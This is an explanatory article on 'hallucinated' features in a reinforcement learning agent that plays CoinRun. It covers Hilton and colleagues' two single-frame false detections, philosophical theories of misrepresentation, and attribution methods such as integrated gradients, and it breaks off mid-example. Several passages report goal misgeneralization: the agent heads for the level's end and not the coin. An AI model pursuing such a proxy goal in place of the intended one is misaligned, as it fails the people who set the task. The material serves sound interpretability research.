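# Hallucinated features in reinforcement learning agents: when a network responds to an object that is not there

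## The CoinRun agent and the two false detections found in it

Reinforcement learning methods train a program to act by having it try actions in an environment and adjusting it to collect more reward. A program that works from images has to pick out what matters to its task, and it can respond to an object that isn't in the image. Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called this error "hallucination" in *Understanding RL Vision*. They were studying a neural network that plays CoinRun, a simple platform video game, and found two frames of play in which the network reacted to something that was not on the screen.

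In one frame, the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, beside a wall, as it does to a coin. In the other, it responded to the player's own character, crouching, as it does to a buzzsaw, one of the game's deadly obstacles. Each error lasted a single frame, and neither changed what the character did. These two frames are still the direct evidence for hallucinated features in reinforcement learning agents.

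### The game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure how well an agent copes with levels it has never met. Here, "agent" means both the network and the character it controls. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. The level may contain stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, chasms with lava at the bottom, and boxes that the character can walk past or stand on. Touching a buzzsaw, an enemy or lava kills the character at once. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps, depending on difficulty.

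The game generates each level at random from a number called the seed. It first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Researchers call this procedural generation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it forces an agent to generalise over a series of related tasks, whereas a fixed set of levels would let the agent overfit. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one type of network on only 100 levels, it solved 99.4% of those levels and 66.6% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the same type of network solved about 98% of both. A network trained on a new level every time benefits much more from detecting coins, saws and enemies wherever they appear than from memorising routes.

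Only the layout is random, though. The game uses a small set of drawings for its objects, and Hilton and colleagues note that it contains only a few visual patterns at the level of fine detail. To play well, a network needs just enough vision to tell these drawings apart.

At each timestep, the network receives an observation, which is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. The timing of a jump depends on speed, which a single image does not show, so the game paints two small squares into the top left corner. The shade of the left square shows the character's horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the right square does the same for falling and rising. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents could also learn from several frames at once, or with a memory, but learned fastest with the painted squares. A later edition of the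 game, in the Procgen collection, leaves the squares out, but Hilton and colleagues used the original.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes training levels in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues also mention that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. This matters for the coin case because a network trained on such levels has hardly any opportunity to learn what a coin looks like apart from its usual surroundings.

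### Policy and value

The network computes two outputs from each observation. The policy is a probability for each of nine actions: left, right, up, down, two diagonal jumps, and three that do nothing. The program samples the next action from these probabilities. The value function is a single number, the network's estimate of the reward still to come.

"Reward still to come" has an exact meaning. *Reinforcement Learning* defines the return from timestep *t* as the sum of the later rewards *r*, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

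*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect if it keeps following its policy. Discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one. In the survey's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

CoinRun has only one reward, so the discounted sum of rewards has a single term. If the coin counts as 1, a run that reaches it after *T* steps returns γ to the power *T*, and a run that never reaches it returns 0. The value is the average of these outcomes, weighted by probability. Hilton and colleagues, who set γ at 0.999, therefore describe it as a time-discounted probability of completing the level and give it as a percentage. At that setting, a coin the character is certain to reach has a value of about 95% from 50 steps away and about 61% from 500. The trained network failed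 only around one level in 200, so when its value is 95%, most of the missing five points probably reflect waiting time, and very little reflects danger.

Hilton and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. During training, PPO compares how an action turned out with the critic's estimate, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an online post about the same experiments as the goal misgeneralization paper, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) stress that the agent does not choose its actions directly from this estimate, so the policy can favour actions the value function rates poorly. A sudden change in value therefore indicates a change inside the network that may or may not show in the character's movements.

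### The network and its features

The network is convolutional, the usual design for images. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and computes how strongly each filter matches the input at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. This network has five convolutional layers. The first applies 16 filters to patches of 7 by 7 pixels, and the other four each apply 32 filters to 5 by 5 patches of the previous layer's output. Four pooling steps each halve the resolution. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. The network ends in ten output units, one for the value and nine for the actions. Value and policy share the same internal layers, so a false response in an early layer can reach both.

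A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighting of its channels, that responds to a recognisable kind of thing. Hilton and colleagues found features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which compresses many channels into a few directions. Most of these directions lay close to a single channel. The researchers labelled each direction by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "long left-facing wall".

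These labels are less precise than they look. The coin feature also responds strongly to the left velocity square when it is white, which happens whenever the character runs right at full speed. Another feature is labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Hilton pointed out that the network often uses this feature for platforms with no buzzsaws, although every example patch contains a saw. The patches show only the strongest responses, so a feature that gives saws a little weight can have saws in all of its patches. A report that "the buzzsaw feature" responded therefore means only that a direction usually associated with buzzsaws responded.

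Hilton and colleagues found the features for objects mainly in the third convolutional layer, which they call 2b, and had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the other layers. This was partly because they had reduced an existing architecture from 12 convolutional layers to five. Of all their changes, this one seemed to matter most, because it gathered object features into one layer instead of leaving them spread over several. They trained the network for about 2 billion timesteps. An ordinary CoinRun network, with more layers, might contain the same kinds of error and make them harder to find.

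They also gave the network no memory, because a network that depends only on the current image is easier to study one frame at a time. This contributed to one of the failures they examined, in which a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. With no memory of the saw, the agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. The lack of memory also limits the harm a false detection can do, because the network retains nothing from the misleading frame once it has passed.

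### The coin case

Hilton and colleagues used advantage estimates, which measure how much better or worse an action turned out than the value function predicted, to find timesteps where the difference was large. They then applied integrated gradients to those frames. This method divides the value function's output among the activations that produced it, which let them see which features contributed to the output and where in the image they were.

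At one point in the recorded play, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. Hilton and colleagues attributed the rise to a yellow-brown curve in the scenery that happened to be beside a wall, and concluded that the network had falsely detected a coin there.

A rise of three points is more than half of the five that a value of 95% leaves to gain. Because of discounting, a coin that the character is sure to reach is worth 95% from about 51 steps away and 98% from about 20. For one frame, the network's estimate rose as much as if the coin were about 30 steps nearer.

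It is unclear how much of this was due to the shape and how much to the wall, since real coins stand beside walls and the two together looked something like the usual end of a level. Langosco and colleagues compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. That agent was a different network, trained on the Procgen edition, so the result does not carry over directly to Hilton's, where attribution assigned part of the value to the coin feature. When jbkjr and Langosco ran Hilton's published model on levels with the coin moved to a random place, the character went past the coin to the right-hand end unless it bumped into the coin by accident. Hilton agreed in his comment that the agent's behaviour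 is best understood as heading for the far end and not for the coin.

None of this rules out a false coin detection, because coins can affect the value function even if they don't affect the policy, and the test with moved coins measured only behaviour. But "mistaken for a coin" may be slightly too narrow a description of the frame. It is at least as plausible that the network responded to a coin-like shape where a coin would normally be, and would have responded much less to the same shape over open ground.

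### The buzzsaw case

At another point the value fell from 94% to 85%, again for one timestep. The character, grey-blue in this level, was crouching against a mottled background. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had misidentified the character as a buzzsaw.

This frame is harder to interpret than the other because it also contained a real buzzsaw, which could in principle have caused some of the fall. The attribution showed a larger negative contribution from the character, so Hilton and colleagues assigned the main effect to the misjudged character. Their reading therefore depends on whether the attribution correctly separated two negative contributions within one image.

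The error was also bigger than in the coin case. If the distance to the coin stayed the same, a fall from 94% to 85% means the estimated chance of finishing the level dropped by about a tenth. In a test over 10,000 levels, the same network lost 0.37% of them to buzzsaws. A one-in-ten risk of death is far higher than that result suggests, even though some moments are more dangerous than the average level.

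The character caused this error, which is a little surprising because it is at the centre of every observation the network has received, and a saw in that spot would already have ended the level. But a convolutional filter applies the same test everywhere in the image, so layer 2b can make little use of the character's fixed position. Any correction has to come from later layers, and in this frame they evidently did not correct the error.

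Solving CoinRun does not take much visual ability, and Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by certain small configurations of pixels, which could explain both false detections. These shortcuts work well on the narrow range of images the game produces, but a piece of scenery or a crouching figure on a busy background may occasionally form the right configuration by chance. The image stays centred on the character, so the scenery shifts as the character moves, which would usually break up the pattern by the next frame. That would explain why the errors lasted exactly one timestep. Hilton and colleagues did not test this explanation on the two frames, so it remains a conjecture.

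"Understanding RL Vision" reports that the errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. This is plausible because the agent samples a new action at every timestep, and a level takes at least several dozen timesteps. False detections in other frames could still affect behaviour. When the agent failed a level, an unlucky draw of actions was often part of the cause, and a false detection during a difficult jump could make a bad draw more likely.

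Hilton and colleagues write only that they found "a couple of cases" of such errors. They do not give an error rate or the number of frames they searched, and a rate cannot be estimated from two examples chosen for their unusually large errors.

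## What counts as a hallucinated feature

Anyone who wants to find more cases like the two in CoinRun has to decide what to count. Hilton and colleagues wrote that the network "hallucinated" a feature not present in the observation. That is enough to point at two examples, but it is loose in one respect. A feature is a direction in layer 2b, so it is always present in the network. What is missing is the object that usually sets it off. A stricter definition needs four conditions, all of them true of the same frame:

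1. The feature normally responds to one kind of object, such as coins.
2. The feature responds in this frame.
3. No object of that kind is there.
4. The later layers use the response as they use a correct detection.

None of this implies that the network experiences anything. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) asks what it takes for part of a network to represent a property of its input. She uses "represent" in a similarly thin sense, applying it only to components of a system. One of her examples has the same structure as the coin case. BERT, a language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The example is invented, but such explanations are common, and they make sense only if there is a fact about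 how the network represented the word.

She proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. A hallucinated feature is an activation that misrepresents the property by responding to something absent.

### Why each condition is there

Without a normal response, the present response has nothing to be wrong about. An activation by itself is just a number. Harding argues that a single activation carries information only as part of the pattern of activations that the network produces over a whole range of inputs. Let *Z* be whether a coin is in view, and *h* the activation of the coin feature. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

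*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the coin beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. Harding's test is to train a small classifier, or probe, to predict *Z* from *h*, and then to try it on fresh inputs. The probe's expected loss sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a good enough probe guarantees that *h* carries some information.

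A feature can pass this test and still make mistakes, so "normally" can mean well short of "always". As an invented example, suppose a coin is in view in 10% of frames, and a feature responds in all of those frames and in 1% of the others. About one in twelve of its responses is then false. But the feature still reduces the average uncertainty about the coin from 0.47 bits to about 0.045, so it provides roughly 90% of the information that a perfect detector would.

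The phrase "one kind of object" also assumes that a single direction represents each kind of object. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several common assumptions that other researchers have criticised, including that a concept is a single direction, that it sits in a single layer and that it stays the same across contexts. The survey cites work that found 800 perpendicular directions, each of which steers a language model towards writing code. CoinRun provides a milder example. After Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction, the agent still avoided many saws, so it had some other way of detecting them. One direction may therefore respond falsely while another part of the same network responds correctly.

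Requiring the feature to respond in the frame distinguishes a hallucination from a miss, where a real coin produces no response, and from a jump in value unrelated to the coin feature. The strength of the response matters too. Harding measures how much information an activation gives a probe by how certain the probe's answer is. The activation gives the least information when the probe assigns "coin" a probability of one half, and a great deal when the probability is close to 0 or 1, whether or not the answer is correct. A claim of hallucination needs a confident false answer, because a middling probability could equally reflect reasonable uncertainty about an ambiguous shape.

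The last condition, on use, is the most demanding. Features in a hidden layer may respond to many things without affecting any output, and it would be odd to call these responses errors of the network. Harding tests for use by removing the information about one property from an activation while leaving the rest intact. If the network then does its task worse, it was using that information. The definition here also requires a false response to have the same kind of effect as a true one. In CoinRun, a coin response normally raises the value and a buzzsaw response lowers it, and both false responses changed the value in the same direction as the true ones.

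*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that compares its inputs, for instance to decide whether two faces show the same expression. An internal variable stands for sameness because of the part it plays in producing the answer. When the network treats two different inputs as the same, the paper finds it natural to call this misrepresentation, which "perhaps" helps explain the wrong output. The caution seems right, since the explanation works only if the variable was playing its usual part on that occasion.

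A feature can count as used without changing the agent's behaviour, because a false value estimate is already an error in one of the network's outputs. How much harm that error does is not part of the definition. If the definition required a change in what the character did, neither CoinRun case would qualify.

### The disjunction problem

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the coin feature made a mistake. The argument goes as follows:

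1. A feature represents whatever reliably makes it respond.
2. Coins reliably make this feature respond.
3. So do yellow-brown curves of a certain shape beside walls.
4. The feature therefore represents "a coin or such a curve".
5. The frame contained such a curve.
6. The feature therefore responded to something it represents, and made no error.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the feature's meaning turns into an "or" statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984 and published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* in 1987. The problem is an objection to the simple theory that a mental symbol means whatever causes it. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, uses the example of a cat that causes someone's symbol for "dog". Under the simple theory, any reason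 to say that the symbol misrepresents the cat is a better reason to say that it means "dog or cat". The same argument applies to every possible error, so the theory implies that a symbol can never misrepresent anything.

Cummins argues that any cause becomes reliable once the situation is described in enough detail, so even a single accident like the curve can count as a reliable cause. The point is easier to make for the CoinRun network. It has no memory and its weights are fixed, so any image that sets off a feature once will always set it off.

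The "or" reading is also plausible. Nobody says the network is hallucinating a saw when its "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature responds to a platform. A definition of hallucination should not count the same kind of response as an error in another feature just because the researchers gave that feature a shorter label.

The first premise is the weak point. On all theories of content that allow for error, only some causes of a response determine what it represents, though the theories differ about which ones.

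### Normal conditions and dependence

The simplest proposal is that a thought is about only what causes it under normal conditions. A fox in fog may trigger the thought of a dog, but a fox in good light does not, so the thought is about dogs. This doesn't help much with CoinRun, because the frame with the yellow-brown curve came from ordinary play, in a level made by the usual generator, at the usual resolution. Only the error was abnormal, and calling the frame abnormal for that reason would be circular.

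Fodor's own solution was that false causes depend on true ones. Shrews cause thoughts of mice only because mice do, and not the other way around. By the same reasoning, curves activate the coin feature only because coins do. Cummins objects that this depends on how one imagines breaking the connection between coins and the feature. If a researcher changed the filters so that coin-like pixels no longer activated the feature, neither coins nor curves would activate it. But if the game's designers redrew the coins in blue, the coins would stop activating the feature and the yellow-brown curves would still activate it. The dependence runs in one direction only if one uses different rules for breaking the coin connection and the curve connection.

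The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Adams and Aizawa with a further difficulty, which is that an electrode could trigger the brain state for "dog" whether or not dogs can trigger it. This is mostly a thought experiment for brains, but researchers do the equivalent to networks whenever they write a number directly into a hidden layer.

### The reply from function

A better reply appeals to the function of the response. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, and a detector can likewise have the function of indicating something even when it is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a family of such theories, in which functions come from natural selection, learning or some similar process.

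Fred Dretske's version is the closest to reinforcement learning. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary, conditioning links an inner state to a movement because the state indicates some condition in the world, and indicating that condition becomes the state's function. Similarly, during training on CoinRun, the coin response came to raise the network's value estimate because reward tended to follow when a coin was in view. If a curve in the scenery raised the estimate with no coin nearby, the estimate would have been less accurate, and training would have pushed slightly against that effect. On this view, the network has its coin response because of coins, even though curves can trigger it.

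Fodor made two objections to accounts that rely on a learning period. First, there is no clear moment at which a person stops learning. This does not apply to a network whose training stops at a known step. Second, if a fox had appeared the day before lessons ended, the learner would have responded to it too, so perhaps the learner acquired "dog or fox" all along. This objection applies to networks too. The same generator draws the scenery during and after training, so the network very probably met similar curves while it was learning and sometimes responded to them. To answer the objection, one has to say that function depends on which responses improved the network's predictions, and that a response can occur many times in training without improving them.

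In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske himself raised a deeper problem. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the low-oxygen mud where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. Whether the magnets have then misrepresented anything depends on their function. They have if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

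The coin case may have this structure. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. If the coin feature's function is to indicate one of these configurations, and the curve happened to produce it, then the feature worked as it should.

Philosophers who want to explain how meaning arises in nature cannot appeal to what a teacher or designer intended, because intentions are part of what they are trying to explain. Someone studying a video game can appeal to its design. Cobbe and colleagues attached the reward to the coin, not to an arrangement of yellow pixels, and this gives a standard for which detections serve the task. But the standard applies to the task, and the network may have met it in a way nobody intended.

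### The reply from use

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a representation represents depends on how it is used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and it represents whatever has to be the case for the consumer to succeed in its usual way. For example, small dark moving things set off a signal in a frog's visual system, and the frog's tongue shoots out. The tongue's movement feeds the frog only if food is there, so the signal represents food. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls stand for leopards, eagles and snakes because those are the dangers that make each response appropriate.

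In the CoinRun network, the layers up to 2b are the producer and the later layers are the consumer. The later layers respond to a coin detection by raising the estimate of future reward, which is accurate only if the reward really is closer or more certain. A curve in the scenery does not make the reward closer or more certain. The same reasoning rules out the pixel configuration as what the detection represents, because those pixels without a coin do not make the higher estimate accurate. This reply is stronger for the network than for frogs, because the network's training objective is written down, whereas nobody can look up what a frog's visual system is for. Anyone can also compare the value estimate in a frame with the reward that followed.

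Defining what a feature represents by its use has a drawback, which Paul Pietroski illustrated with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They acquire a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see something red. Selection favours the state only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators and not redness, which Pietroski finds implausible. CoinRun's "long left-facing wall" feature could have a similar history. If it raises the value estimate because levels end at such walls, a strict reading of use makes it a detector of "reward nearby". Its response to a wall in the middle of a level would then be a false detection, even though the wall is there.

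For this reason, the definition determines what a feature stands for first by the kind of object it normally responds to, and then by which of those responses the later layers can rely on, rather than by use alone. In the coin case, the feature could still stand for "coin", "coin at the end of a level" or "reward nearby". Its response to the frame was an error on all of these readings, assuming that Hilton and colleagues were right that the shape was only scenery and that the end of the level had not come closer. The response was correct only if the feature stood for "this arrangement of pixels", which the argument from use excludes. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper on the same kind of ambiguity in animals, says that the general problem has no satisfactory answer yet. It is therefore safer to call the response an error than to specify exactly what the feature was wrong about.

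### What a correction would change

Harding's criteria do not choose between "coin" and "coin or such a curve" at the outset, because the researcher has to name the property first. A probe for the "or" property might do as well as a probe for coins, or slightly better. The two readings come apart over what would happen if someone corrected the activation. Harding counts an activation as misrepresenting a property if the output would improve after a change that brings the activation closer to the truth about that property and leaves everything else alone. Let *p* be the true answer, *g* a probe and *a*(*h*) the activation after the change. "Closer to the truth" then means

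*D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the truth is simply that there is no coin, the formula requires each of these probes to give "no coin" a higher probability than before.

If the feature means "coin", its activation in this frame is a mistake, and correcting it should bring the value back from 98% towards 95%. If it means "coin or such a curve", the activation is correct. But the value was still too high, so the sceptic has to place the mistake in the later layers, which raised the value in response to a curve. This reading doesn't explain why they would do that.

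*Representation in large language models* (2025) compares its own account of representation with Harding's and leaves out Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. Harding wants representation to explain why a network succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. This is a fair point about the coin case, since a false coin response explains the rise in value only together with the fact that later layers raise the value estimate when they receive a coin response. But that is a reason to keep the condition on use, and the definition of a hallucinated feature can hardly omit error, whatever one decides about representation in general.

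The same paper objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her verdicts less general. This matters little for CoinRun as long as the game stays the same. But if researchers moved the coin or changed what earned the reward, a response that was useful in the old game might become useless even though the network hadn't changed.

### The white velocity square

The coin feature also responds to the white velocity square in the top left corner. Taken literally, the definition seems to count this response as a hallucinated coin whenever the character runs right at full speed, which would be absurd because of where the response occurs.

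Hilton and colleagues searched for the observations that most activated the feature at each position. Coins never appear in the left half of an observation, and the velocity square appears only in its corner. A response in the corner therefore carries information about speed, and one on the right about coins. The later layers can distinguish the two because the pooling steps leave a grid of about 4 by 4 positions, and the fully connected layers have separate weights for each. These layers very likely use the response in the corner as a measure of speed, because the network would otherwise play badly at full speed, but this is inferred from the architecture rather than measured.

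Millikan's theory allows for this. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and she counts the place and time of the splash as part of the signal, since a splash here and now means danger here and now. Similarly, the unit that represents a coin in CoinRun is the feature at a position. When position is included, the velocity square fails two of the four conditions, because the feature does not normally respond to coins in that corner and the later layers probably do not use the response as a coin detection. If a pale patch of scenery to the right of the character activated the same feature and raised the value, the response would count as a hallucinated coin.

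### Hidden objects and memory

"No object of that kind is there" can refer to the image or to the environment it shows. For most CoinRun frames the two agree, because the game draws the objects around the character. They differed in one failure, when a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The saw was still in the level, and the character died on it.

The network missed a saw that was in the level, but its features made no mistake about the image, which did not show the saw. The image is the better standard for this network because, without memory, the network has no other information to use. Judging by the image also helps identify the right remedy, since memory might have saved the character but sharper detectors would not have.

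Judging by the image has one awkward consequence. Suppose the enemy's outline had set off the buzzsaw feature while the enemy was hiding a real saw. This would count as a hallucination, even though the saw was there and the response might have kept the character alive. Philosophers of perception call such cases in people veridical hallucinations. The verdict seems acceptable here because the response would have been right by luck, since the same outline would set off the feature just as strongly with no saw behind it.

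An agent with memory needs a different standard. If it has watched a saw disappear behind an enemy and its saw feature stays active, it is representing the level correctly. Judging it by the current image would count everything it remembered as a hallucination, so the object has to be absent from the world. Even that is not enough, because an enemy may turn round while out of view and make the agent's record of its position false through no fault in its vision. It seems best to count a response as a hallucination only if the object is absent and the earlier observations gave no good reason to expect it there. This is harder to apply than the standard for a single image, since someone has to judge what the earlier observations supported. Robot policies that grasp at empty places raise the same difficulty.

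### Illusion or hallucination

Philosophers of perception usually separate illusions from hallucinations. In an illusion, a person perceives a real thing but takes it for something else or sees it as having properties it lacks. In a hallucination, the person seems to perceive something when no real thing is there to perceive. By this standard, both CoinRun cases were illusions, because one frame contained a curve and the other contained a crouching character.

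The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal theories draws a related distinction between two groups of causes that a theory of content has to exclude. The first includes foxes at odd angles and papier-mâché dogs, and the second includes LSD, electrodes and brain tumours. The CoinRun errors clearly belong in the first group. The network could hardly produce the second kind of error during normal play, because the current image alone determines its activations. Someone would have to edit the activations directly to produce a false response without a visible cause.

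"Illusory feature" would therefore be more accurate. It would also be more useful in practice, because "hallucination" suggests activity that arises inside the network, while the evidence suggests that the network is poor at telling apart things in the image. Training the network on more varied scenery would therefore be a better way to remove the errors than looking for a source of noise. However, readers will meet the original term, and Hilton and colleagues put it in quotation marks themselves. The definition also applies whether a curve, a memory or an electrode set the feature off, because it depends only on whether the object is absent and how the later layers use the response.

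### False frames, false values and false statements

In CoinRun, the network responded wrongly to an accurate image. In machine learning, "hallucination" can also refer to errors that occur elsewhere, such as in the image itself. Some reinforcement learning systems include a world model, a network that learns to predict the next image from the current one and the chosen action, so that the agent can practise inside the predictions. A world model may draw a coin where the real game would have none, or turn an enemy into a reward between frames. A policy that responds to the drawn coin is reading its input correctly, so it has no hallucinated feature in the sense defined here, although it may learn something false about the game.

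Planning researchers also use the term "hallucinated values." A planner may use an imperfect model to imagine a situation that could never occur in the real environment. The agent has no experience of that situation, so nothing has corrected its estimate of the situation's value. If the planner adjusts the value of a real situation towards that estimate, the error spreads to places that the agent does visit. The CoinRun spikes were also errors of value, but they came from misreading a real frame, and the network did no planning. A planner could produce a hallucinated value without images or object features.

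With language models, "hallucination" usually means a false statement presented as fact, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Finding one requires comparing the output with the world, whereas finding a hallucinated feature requires comparing an internal response with the input. The final output may still be good, as the character's movements were in both CoinRun cases. The two kinds of hallucination can overlap. If BERT did treat "waltzes" as a verb, it misidentified a word in its input, much as the CoinRun network misidentified a piece of scenery, and this led to its wrong output for the sentence. A model can, by contrast, invent a book title without misinterpreting the question.

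## Reading features from attributions in a hidden layer

A hallucinated feature is an error inside the network, so comparing the image with the character's movements will not reveal it. Hilton and colleagues found their two cases by dividing the value estimate among the activations of layer 2b and grouping those activations into features they could name. Many tools for explaining agents work on pixels instead, which is simpler but does not show which features those pixels activated in the network.

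### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map is an overlay on the observation that marks the places that matter to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring. They took an agent trained on an Atari game, blurred one small patch of the current frame, and ran the network on both versions of the frame. The saliency of the patch for the value function is

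*S* = ½ (*V*(original) − *V*(blurred))²

They repeated this for patches five pixels apart, and used a similar formula for the policy.

These maps are good at showing where an agent gets its information. To test them, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent would most likely make. Some agents trained with correct hints and others with random ones. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. The maps also helped 31 students who compared two Breakout agents. Without maps, 35.5% picked the agent trained with random hints as the more robust one, and with maps 58.1% did.

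In the coin case, suppose that blurring the yellow-brown curve had brought the value back from 98% to 95%. The saliency of the curve would be ½ × 0.03², or 0.00045. If blurring the crouching character in the buzzsaw case had brought the value back from 85% to 94%, its saliency would be nine times as high. Both would appear as bright patches, but because the formula squares the difference, the map would not show that one had raised the value and the other had lowered it. Leaving out the square would fix that, but the map still would not identify what the network had detected. The curve would be just as bright if the network had taken it for the end of a platform, or had responded to the corner between the curve and the wall.

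Newer methods have the same limitation. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), trained a second network, VisionMask, to produce a map for each action the agent could take, giving every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The training favours maps whose highlighted pixels are enough to make the agent choose the same action, while the remaining pixels leave it with no preference among actions. It also penalises large highlighted areas. In Super Mario Bros., the agent kept its original action on 95.9% of images masked with VisionMask's maps, compared with 16.9% for the blurring method. This comparison favours VisionMask because it was trained to produce almost exactly this result.

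In one example, VisionMask highlighted a Piranha Plant, and removing the plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right. This is good evidence that the plant's pixels mattered, but the explanation that Mario moved left "to avoid the Piranha Plant" came from a person looking at the picture. Such descriptions are probably accurate enough in most frames. They fail in a hallucination, because the person names what is in the image, while the network has responded to it as something else. If an attribution map highlighted the curve in CoinRun, a person would see only scenery there and might conclude that the network was using irrelevant background. VisionMask would also have little to explain in the coin case, because it explains actions and only the value is known to have changed.

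Researchers still use saliency maps on CoinRun. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared maps for five agents and reported that one came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects. Here too, the person reading the map named the objects. The agents trained on only ten levels, few enough to memorise.

An earlier article about image classifiers, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, questioned whether pixels are the right unit of explanation. The meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it, and a single pixel is much lower-level than a concept such as "coin". The article recommended working with hidden layers, and Hilton and colleagues did this for CoinRun.

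### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Hilton and colleagues treated the network as two functions joined at layer 2b. The first, *A*, turns an observation *x* into the layer's activations. The second, *F*, turns those activations into the value:

*V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*))

Layer 2b has 32 channels on a grid of about 32 by 32 positions, so *A*(*x*) is a list of roughly 33,000 numbers. Attribution assigns each number a share of the value.

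A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value changes when that activation changes slightly. But the gradient can be misleading about large changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the function would be 0 if the input were 0. A strong coin response would also get no credit if increasing it further had no effect on the later layers.

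Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. Hilton and colleagues used a baseline where every activation is zero, and a straight path along which all activations grow in proportion. With α as the fraction of the path covered, the attribution is

*A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα

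where ∇*F* is the list of gradients and ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own entry in the other list. In the example of the flat function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the input of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole rise.

The attributions always add up to the change in output between the two ends of the path, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. By the chain rule, as α increases, *F* changes at a rate equal to the sum of each activation times its gradient at that point on the path. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0), which is *V*(*x*) − *F*(0).

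A positive attribution means that increasing the channel's response at that position raised the value, on average over the path, and a negative attribution means that it lowered the value. The sign can be read this way because layer 2b replaces negative numbers with zero, so its activations are never negative. A channel that did not respond gets an attribution of exactly zero.

#### A worked example

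Suppose that the later layers receive only a coin feature *c* and a wall feature *w*, and compute

*F* = 0.5 + 0.1*c* + 0.2*cw*

The last term makes a coin count for more when there is a wall. The value is 0.8 when *c* = *w* = 1 and 0.5 at the baseline, so there is a difference of 0.3 to divide.

The gradient for the coin is 0.1 + 0.2*w*, and the gradient for the wall is 0.2*c*. On the straight path, *c* and *w* both equal α, so the attributions are

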